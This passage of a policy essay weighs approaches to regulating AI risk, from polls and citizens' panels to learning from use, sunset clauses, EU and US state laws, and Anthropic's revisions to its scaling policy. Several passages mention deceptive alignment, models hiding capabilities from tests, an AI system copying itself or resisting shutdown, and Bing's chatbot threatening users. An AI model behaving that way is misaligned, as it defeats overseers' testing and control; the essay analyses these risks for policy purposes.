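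The survey that best shows which risk people mean is the one in Talking Points Memo. In August 2026 its researchers questioned a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, of whom 65% opposed a data centre in their community, and asked for reasons in their own words. The answers were mostly local:

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
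| General distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

People explaining why they dislike a building are unlikely to mention human extinction, so their silence on it doesn't prove that they are unworried. But it does mean that nobody should cite opposition to data centres as support for a law on catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues come close to doing so when they say that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. They report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill to require audits of AI systems that help build new models. That may be a good idea, but the exit polls don't show whether voters want it.

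These polls also can't show whether concern is informed. If many respondents became afraid through an informational cascade, a pollster would still count each of them separately. Interviewing them in private would not help, because they sincerely hold the belief.

### Citizens who have heard the evidence

*Fear of Democracy* ended by raising the difficult task of designing procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews. A comment in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Risk regulation* (2006) called the review better as a critique than as a plan for building institutions. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are the most developed attempts to design such procedures. In an assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lot, who then question experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a larger random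 group before and after a similar process, so researchers can see how opinions change.

South Korea used citizen deliberation to settle a dispute over nuclear power, the technology that Slovic's subjects dreaded most. In 2017 the government stopped work on two partly built reactors and let a panel of 471 citizens decide whether to finish them. More than a third of people in the opening survey were undecided. After a month of study and a final weekend of discussion, 59.5% of the panel voted to finish the reactors, but a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. It would have been hard to get such a nuanced answer from a simple poll. Reedy (2023) also finds that participatory and deliberative methods have had some success on nuclear questions.

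In 2019 two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days on whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations more weight for recruitment and criminal justice. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with about 1,500 people in four countries, who generally became more positive about AI. Meta sells AI products, so a regulator would want a poll run by an independent organiser before relying on that result. Both exercises were about everyday uses of AI, which people can picture much more easily than loss of control.

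Citizens will struggle when experts contradict one another. Rountree (2021), in *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, studied this difficulty in two Oregon panels that examined ballot measures for other voters. Gastil, Knobloch, Kahan and colleagues are hopeful because trial juries work even in divided societies. But trial juries usually decide whether something has already happened, and a panel on AI would have to judge something unprecedented.

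It would be better to leave the probabilities to experts and ask citizens about the trade-offs. A panel of citizens could say, for example, how high the risk of extinction would have to be before it accepted a licence that delayed medical cures by six months. Officials could use the answer to set the weight on the worst outcome in Farber's rule. Meeting on a fixed schedule, or some months after an incident, would keep the panel from repeating the week's headlines. Whoever chose the witnesses would still have a good deal of influence, so the selection should be public.

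### An experiment on refusal

Researchers could test part of the dispute between Kahan and Sunstein by describing an AI system to a random sample of people and varying the stated chance of catastrophe, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein did with arsenic. If people opposed the system equally at 1 in 100 and at 1 in a million, Sunstein might call that neglect of probability. But someone who refuses on principle to let a company risk her life would also oppose it equally at both odds.

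The researchers would therefore need to keep the probability fixed while varying how gruesome the description is and whether the people exposed have agreed to the risk and share in the benefits. Opposition that rises with the gruesome details is probably a mistake, but officials should not try to correct opposition that falls once people have consented, because it expresses a value.

They could then repeat the questions after several days of deliberation, with a comparison group that stayed at home. If most of the concern disappeared, Sunstein's explanation would look right for AI. If it persisted among people who understood the evidence, a regulator could no longer dismiss it as an error of fact. Kahan's experiments suggest that participants might instead divide along political lines as they learned more, in which case elected politicians would have to choose between the sides.

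## The case for learning from use before regulating

Expert reviews, risk rankings and citizens' panels are all ways to judge a technology before most people have used it. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, believed that societies learn much of what they know about a technology's dangers by using it. In his view, a government that bans a technology until somebody proves it safe prevents people from gaining the experience that would have made it safer.

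### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent harms, from resilience, the ability to recover from harms and learn from them. Banning a risky drug is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases gives a society resilience. A 1988 review of his work by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that risk managers already knew this distinction. Wildavsky went further and argued that too much anticipation makes people less safe.

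Wildavsky had to defend this view soon after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which seemed to refute his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, he replied that his opponents wanted to allow no trials without a guarantee against error. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical accident after another.

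Wildavsky also worried that precaution makes the rest of society more vulnerable. Money spent on preventing imagined harms can't be used to deal with unforeseen ones. High safety costs drive out small organisations, and the large ones that remain tend to respond alike, so an unexpected failure is more likely to become a catastrophe. He therefore wanted a variety of energy sources, and would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. By the same reasoning, he might have objected to an economy that ran on two or three AI models.

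Gans (2024) reached a similar conclusion about AI with a mathematical model. If regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The argument is stronger when people can later stop using the technology.

Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that a hospital AI tool has a fault that laboratory tests cannot reveal. If the tool had this fault and every hospital adopted it, it would kill 1,000 patients before anyone noticed. A trial in 1% of hospitals would reveal the fault after about 10 deaths, so starting with the trial reduces the expected deaths from 100 to 1. This assumes that a smaller trial does proportionately less harm and that doctors notice the harm when it happens.

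### Three proposals for AI

Bronwyn Howell, who teaches at Victoria University of Wellington's business school, argues that rules cannot prevent harms nobody could have foreseen, and concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI. She would write rules for particular uses instead of for AI in general, which makes sense because hospitals and banks will learn different lessons from their mistakes. She would also prepare ways to compensate people when something goes wrong, probably through insurance.

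Howell's plan for compensation has more serious problems. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) agrees with Howell that even sophisticated lists of risks miss harms that emerge only in use, but argues that victims struggle to win compensation because the law requires them to trace the cause and prove negligence or a defect. A government could require developers to carry insurance or could change the burden of proof, but it would have to do so before the harm occurred.

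Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, puts more weight on experiments. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) wants Congress to let developers release new models, encourage people to use them and collect information about the results. He recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision with some rules suspended, and safe harbours, which protect companies from legal action if they meet set conditions. Under this approach, society would tolerate "small and diverse" errors and learn from them. In a later policy brief, Frazier (2026) describes the traditional American approach as spreading a technology, correcting proven harms step by step and then generalising the policies that work.

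Errors will stay small and diverse only if the systems differ, because one flaw in a model used by thousands of businesses can affect all of them at once. Frazier would also stop states from enforcing laws that treat the smallest possibility of existential disaster as grounds for extreme precaution. He criticises California's SB 53 for its rigid definitions and thresholds, yet that law makes developers report serious safety incidents, and his own approach needs that information.

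Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, offer the most developed version of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly, because organisations try a system on less important work before trusting it with more important work.

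One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but its use in hospitals revealed that it missed two-thirds of cases. One weakness was that it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, through defences such as email filters, which can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and controls on dangerous biological materials, which work against terrorists whether or not they use AI. They oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on open models, because a single leak could defeat it. They would also reject the break-even calculation for a licence, because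 they think that nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe and that a restriction might make one more likely. They also think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They ask which policies would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, rather than estimating probabilities. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and better defences for infrastructure all qualify. Encouraging open models does not, because it might make a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it and say that governments should be ready to change course.

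### How much evidence to require

Other people can learn from a company's mistakes only if they hear about them, so governments have to decide what companies must reveal. They also have to decide how much evidence of danger to require before restricting a technology. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and co-authors including Narayanan argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make strong policy commitments. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

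Bommasani and his co-authors also believe that policy should produce evidence. In a more detailed proposal the following year, they asked governments to encourage outside testing before a model's release and to make companies publish more about their safety practices. Governments would also track harms after release and protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. A government could do all of this before knowing whether a stricter rule was justified.

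*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that waiting for strong evidence can make the evidence harder to obtain. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side win a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a legal motive to attenuate warnings, and a warning that nobody writes down is unlikely to reach a regulator.

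Casper and his colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also complain that the 2024 proposal did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry affiliations. The 2025 proposal lists such affiliations. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

Casper and colleagues base their own solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. A process rule might require developers to register models, document tests or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had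 fully adopted nine of the 15 measures they recommend and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

Both sides want outside testing, disclosure and incident reports. Casper and his colleagues call the risk of making some companies do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is probably true for the largest developers but less obviously so for small ones. The disagreement is harder to resolve if companies submit all the reports and the danger remains uncertain. A government that required strong evidence before imposing strict rules would then hold back, and for an unprecedented catastrophe, it might not get that evidence until the catastrophe happened.

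### A first failure that cannot be reversed

People can learn from an error only if somebody survives to correct it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky still supported guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *Searching for Safety*, he likewise accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better. His theory therefore allows precautions against an AI catastrophe if recovery would be impossible.

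A smaller trial in a hospital reduces the harm from a faulty diagnostic tool, but a system that escaped human control might do as much damage after a release to a hundred users as after a release to a hundred million. If the chance of a fault that lets the system escape is 1 in 10, and the escape would kill a million people, the expected loss is 100,000 lives whatever the size of the trial.

A long run of successes is also weak evidence against a rare failure. Casper and his colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The earlier flights helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. If each launch had a one in four chance of failing, there would still be a 7.5% chance of nine successes in a row.

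Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that dangerous systems are likely to fail early, while the stakes are low. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good answer for systems that fail openly, but a weaker one for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during tests and causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can inspect a system's internal workings, but they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. If tests cannot reliably detect it, good behaviour in small trials is poor evidence of how a system will behave in larger ones. Gradual adoption also does not prevent harm during testing, as some of the AI incidents of 2026 showed.

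They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements removed the doubt. The comparison is imperfect because some research on advanced AI requires people to build it, which could itself add to the danger, whereas observing an asteroid does not make it more dangerous.

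Slow adoption does not prevent misuse, because attackers can use a new capability immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. They still doubt that restrictions would help for long, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They argue that governments should use those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

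The history of computer worms partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time attackers had a large advantage. Defenders recovered with better software, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws. However, they say that governments have invested too little in building resilience against AI. Without that investment, people would suffer the harms of early use and lack the means to recover from them.

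Recovery depends on whether people notice a harm, can trace its cause and can still do something about it. AI harms differ a great deal in these respects:

| Harm | How people could recover | What could prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical or financial software | Withdraw it and correct the fault | Nobody notices the errors |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Restore the systems and repair the flaw | Attacks come faster than repairs |
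| Gradual damage to jobs, news or politics | Change the product or the law | Nobody can prove the cause |
| Pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen | Quarantine, treatments and vaccines | The disease spreads before they are ready |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Shut the system down | The system copies itself or resists |

Recovery here means that society can stop the harm and repair its institutions, even though it can't bring back people who died. The 2010 "flash crash" in the US stock market belongs in the first row. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new limits on trading, including automatic pauses. Social media is closer to the third row. People can usually trace a car crash to its cause, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

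How a company releases its model also affects the chances of recovery. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are on thousands of private machines. Gans's result is therefore a much stronger argument for fast adoption of models that companies can withdraw than for open release. It also exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, because a government that encourages open models cannot withdraw the ones already published.

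An AI model may become politically hard to withdraw even if the company can switch it off. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that interest groups form around a policy experiment faster than evidence about it accumulates. Something similar could happen with AI if hospitals and employers reorganised their work around a system before its faults became clear.

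### What should change a supporter's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the speed of adoption as key to monitor. If organisations began handing consequential decisions to AI within months, without trying it on lesser ones first, the argument from gradual trust would be much weaker. A case of successful deception would damage the argument more. A system might pass its safety tests, behave well for a year in minor jobs and then deliberately cause harm when its owners gave it more access. Even if the damage was limited, supporters would then have to accept that small trials can miss the most dangerous faults.

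For cyberattacks, the useful measure is whether defenders repair flaws before attackers exploit them, especially in poorly protected places such as hospitals. Howell's position would become harder to defend if insurers kept excluding AI from coverage and injured people kept losing in court. So would Frazier's if one flaw in a popular model caused failures across many industries on the same day.

Evidence could also favour learning from use. If several years of wide use produced many small failures, prompt reports and lasting repairs, people who want to require licences for advanced AI should become less confident that ordinary correction is too slow. They could still worry that a system was hiding its faults, so the record would need to include serious attempts by independent testers to find deception.

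Supporters should decide in advance how much of this evidence would justify stricter duties. Otherwise they can treat each failure, however serious, as one more useful lesson. A government could adopt a rule that imposes those duties once the chosen evidence appears.

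## The case for rules that expire, update or depend on evidence

A law passed at the height of a wave of alarm can stay in force long after the alarm has faded, but a government that waits for proof may get it only from the catastrophe. Adaptive rules are meant to avoid both errors. They expire, change when specified evidence appears, or require officials to revise them on a schedule. Legislators can adopt such rules while the evidence is weak because they also decide in advance how the rules could end or become stricter.

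Adaptive rules also make agreement easier. Two legislators who disagree widely about the chance of a disaster are unlikely to agree on a permanent law, but they might agree on a two-year law or on a test result that would change both their minds. Each would accept these terms because they expect the evidence to show that the other is wrong.

### Four ways to build change into a rule

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters therefore need a majority twice, and the second vote usually comes after the original scare is over. Under scheduled review, a rule stays in force but an agency must re-examine it every few years. An adjustable threshold lets officials change a number in a law, such as the amount of computing power above which its duties apply, without new legislation.

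An if-then commitment is a promise by a company or government to put specified safeguards in place if a measured AI capability reaches a certain level. For example, a developer could promise that if a model can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, it won't release the model without filters that block such requests.

The most important difference between these mechanisms is what happens when nobody does anything:

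| Mechanism | Who must act | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature | Whatever it chooses to consider | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | An agency, often with outside scientists | Research since the last review | The old rule continues |
| Adjustable threshold | Officials with delegated power | Changes in the technology | The old number still applies |
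| If-then commitment | Whoever runs the test, usually the developer | A measured capability | The safeguards never start |

Regulators can combine these kinds of rules. Oye's *Lessons of the Past* (2016) describes adaptive licensing for medicines, in which a regulator conditionally approves a drug earlier than usual, at first only for patients likely to gain more than they risk. Doctors then record what happens to those patients, and the regulator revises the label and the licence. An AI regulator could license a model for a few thousand vetted users and widen the licence as evidence accumulated, although a small trial would still miss a fault that the model was hiding.

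### A two-period example

Suppose that a safety rule costs 10 per period and completely prevents a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. There are two periods, and the hazard is real with probability *p*. At the end of the first period, a test will show whether it is real. Without a rule, a real hazard has a 30% chance of striking before the test is ready, and otherwise strikes in the second period. The government has three options:

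- **A permanent rule** costs 20, whether or not the hazard is real.
- **Waiting for the test** costs nothing if the hazard is imaginary. If it is real, there is a 30% chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 300. There is also a 70% chance that the test comes first and the government pays 10 for a rule in the second period, which adds 7. The expected cost is 307*p*.
- **An expiring rule** costs 10 in the first period and another 10 only if the test is positive, so its expected cost is 10 + 10*p*.

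The expiring rule is cheaper than the permanent one unless the hazard is certain. It is cheaper than waiting when 10 + 10*p* is less than 307*p*, or when *p* is above about 3.4%. If the government could choose only between waiting and a permanent rule, *p* would have to be above 6.5% to justify acting. Letting the rule expire therefore roughly halves the probability needed to justify it.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". People often cite it as a reason to postpone regulation, because a government that waits can decide later with better information. It can also favour restraint when going ahead would destroy something irreplaceable, as Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974. A government can drop a rule it turns out not to need, but it can't reverse a catastrophe that the rule would have prevented. The argument is weaker if the rule also does permanent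 harm, for instance if patients die while it delays a treatment.

The calculation also assumes a perfect test. Let *m* be the chance that the test misses a real hazard, which then strikes in the second period because no rule is in place. The expected cost rises to 10 + 10*p* + 990*pm* for the expiring rule and to 307*p* + 693*pm* for waiting, but stays at 20 for the permanent rule. The table compares a perfect test with one that misses a fifth of real hazards.

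| Chance that the hazard is real | Permanent rule | Waiting, perfect test | Expiring rule, perfect test | Waiting, weaker test | Expiring rule, weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 3.1 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| 5% | 20 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| 10% | 20 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 44.6 | 30.8 |

With the weaker test, the expiring rule loses its advantage at 5% and is much worse than a permanent rule at 10%. If the test misses more than about 22% of real hazards, the expiring rule is never the best option. A legislature that ignores a positive test does the same damage as a test that misses the hazard, so the 22% has to include both kinds of failure. Nobody knows how often current tests would miss a model that was deliberately hiding its capabilities.

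A government can reduce this problem by basing renewal on the danger that remains after the test. Suppose *p* is 10% and the test misses one real hazard in ten. A negative result lowers the chance that the hazard is real to about 1.1%, but the expected loss in the second period is still 11. The rule costs 10, so the government should renew it even though the test found nothing.

### Renewal and expiry in practice

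In 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law in the US, under which agencies would close on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Most other states copied it within a few years. Texas has abolished several dozen agencies this way, but legislatures usually renew an agency after some changes, and several states gave up the reviews because they took a lot of work and closed few agencies. An expiry date also gives politicians something to bargain with. In 2017, during a dispute over other laws, the Texas legislature adjourned without passing the bill that would keep the state's medical board open, and the governor had to call a special session.

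Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. It extended those two several times with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection when it next renewed the two powers, in 2015. Both lapsed in 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension.

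The expiry date forced a vote after legislators had learned something important. But they learned it from a leak, after years of renewing a power whose main use was secret. Legislators deciding whether to renew an AI law would be similarly uninformed if companies kept their test results to themselves.

A useful rule can also expire because nothing has gone wrong. From 2007 the federal government required plants that held dangerous chemicals to secure them against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote and its legal authority ran out. The programme would probably have survived if there had been a recent attack. A law to prevent an unprecedented AI catastrophe would always come up for renewal with no such event to point to, and its opponents could cite the quiet years as evidence that it was unnecessary.

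Scheduled reviews avoid accidental expiry, but agencies often don't carry them out. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, assembled 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules. They wanted examples of planned adaptation, in which a government commits in advance to reconsider a policy and gathers new evidence for the review. More than half of the initiatives failed because nobody could confirm that they had happened or because they changed nothing substantial. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or did studies that led to no changes. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of evaluations, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

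Only five programmes qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking lawyers and officials, so they may have missed some, and the survey is old. Still, five is a small number, given that every president from Carter to Clinton had ordered agencies to review their rules.

The air pollution programme was the most developed. Congress required the EPA to review its health standards every five years. The agency missed deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. Even so, the reviews led it to focus on smaller particles as researchers found that these did more harm. It first measured all visible smoke, then concentrated on particles under 10 micrometres, and later on those under 2.5. Congress paid for much of that research, under a ten-year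 plan aimed at the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review encourages such research, because nobody has much reason to study a question the government treats as closed.

AI regulators could not copy this programme directly. Air pollution harms people every day, so five more years of study produce better evidence, whereas five years without a loss of control may reveal very little about how likely one is. Aircraft safety is a better model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. An AI equivalent could study a model's failed attempt to escape its test environment, without waiting for a successful one. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting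 the board's advice. The board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

Agencies have some good reasons to dislike adaptive rules. A rule that may soon disappear is harder to enforce, an agency that changes its mind looks weak, and reviews take money from writing new rules. McCray and colleagues also suggest that companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a changing one, and that campaigners may fear losing to companies when a rule is reopened. In every programme they studied in detail that had become more adaptive, the pressure to do so came from outside the agency. An AI regulator will probably need a similar push from the legislature.

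### The European, Californian and New York laws

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The European Commission must change the threshold "when necessary", for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The change doesn't require a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can block it.

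The article sets no date for an update. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If it does nothing, regulators will spend time on ordinary models, but if it raises the threshold too far, a dangerous model that needed little computing power could escape the extra duties. The Commission can also classify such a model individually, including after an alert from its scientific panel, so the outdated threshold is more likely to waste effort than to let a model known to be dangerous escape those duties.

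The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first, as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reported. Under the original proposal, the duties would have applied a set period after the Commission confirmed that the standards existed, with a final deadline in case it never did. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline. It moved the duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

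The postponement is a poor example of an adaptive rule, because the EU moved the dates without learning that high-risk systems were safer than it had thought. It did have a practical reason, since companies cannot easily comply with unfinished standards. But if a missed deadline for writing standards automatically postpones a law, those who want to weaken the law have a motive to delay the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the delay, but because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU gave itself more time without correcting this.

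California's SB 53 relies on scheduled review. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether those definitions still suit the technology. Its first recommendations to the Legislature are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so the 2025 numbers remain unless the Legislature changes them. Because the review concerns which companies the law covers, the department could complete it every year without considering whether the law's duties are strict enough.

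Companies largely determine the content of those duties. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but only until the company replaces it. A developer could legally weaken its framework shortly before it would have to do something expensive, as long as it explained why.

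New York's RAISE Act is similar in this respect. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year and revise them if necessary. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, with changes that brought it closer to California's, she announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and report annually. Legislators can learn from an annual report that the rules need changing, but they would still have to amend the law.

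### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to adopt a stricter level when its models reached certain capabilities. The company also accepted that it would have to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

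The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It had not proved that the models were dangerous enough to require these safeguards, but acted because it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic (2026) says that the cost was reasonable. The activation is the best evidence so far that an if-then commitment can produce precautions before a disaster.

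The same episode showed how hard the trigger is to measure. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In the two-period example, such a study is like a test whose result always describes the previous period.

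Research ability is no easier to judge. One of Anthropic's old thresholds was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers then found that the new wording could also refer to more productive researchers, and Anthropic had to clarify that it meant faster progress in AI.

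Anthropic had already revised the policy several times. In 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would lead to more tests but no longer to stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month the third level of safeguards came into use, it excluded more kinds of dishonest employee from the threats that level had to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for each change, and some are persuasive. For example, the company found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. But the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides when to amend both, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or is avoiding a burdensome duty.

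The version of 24 February 2026 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on every developer, and that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Under the new text, it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have strong safeguards and it does not. It makes no promise to stop in a close race against careless rivals, the case that many people worry about most. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

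The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw this as a broken promise. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. The first version limited it to an extreme emergency, but the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also think the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that its models had crossed a threshold, since admitting it might mean stopping. They disliked the change at first but came to see it as better than keeping a commitment that Anthropic would not follow.

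That is a fair defence of the company's honesty, but it is also strong evidence against relying on voluntary triggers. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when a competitive company has the most reason to withdraw the promise. Williams and Freund also note that other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without offering anything in return.

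Anthropic does now publish an overall assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. For example, it planned to build a system by January 2027 that would find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged whether it had succeeded, and it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment if it misses one.

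In November 2026 the company slowed down without any trigger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that it moved the early training of its next model from November to January to improve security and other safeguards, and that it said no incident had prompted the delay. It also began requiring its researchers to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to develop later ones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's share price rose on the news, so investors evidently did not regard a short delay as ruinous. But a six-week delay that a company chooses is much easier than an open-ended one imposed because of a test result.

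Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to make some of these decisions. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model if they found its risks unacceptable, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Such a law would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping first, at least among companies in the same country.

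### Choosing the default

Legislatures writing adaptive rules should assume that people will sometimes fail to act. In the two-period example, a rule that nobody reviews leads to a loss of 20 if it continues by default and 10 + 1,000*p* if it lapses. Continuing leads to the smaller loss whenever *p* is above 1%. For a harm that society can repair, such as errors in hiring software, the loss from a lapse is much smaller and a sunset clause makes more sense. Rules against irreversible catastrophes should usually continue until officials decide to end them.

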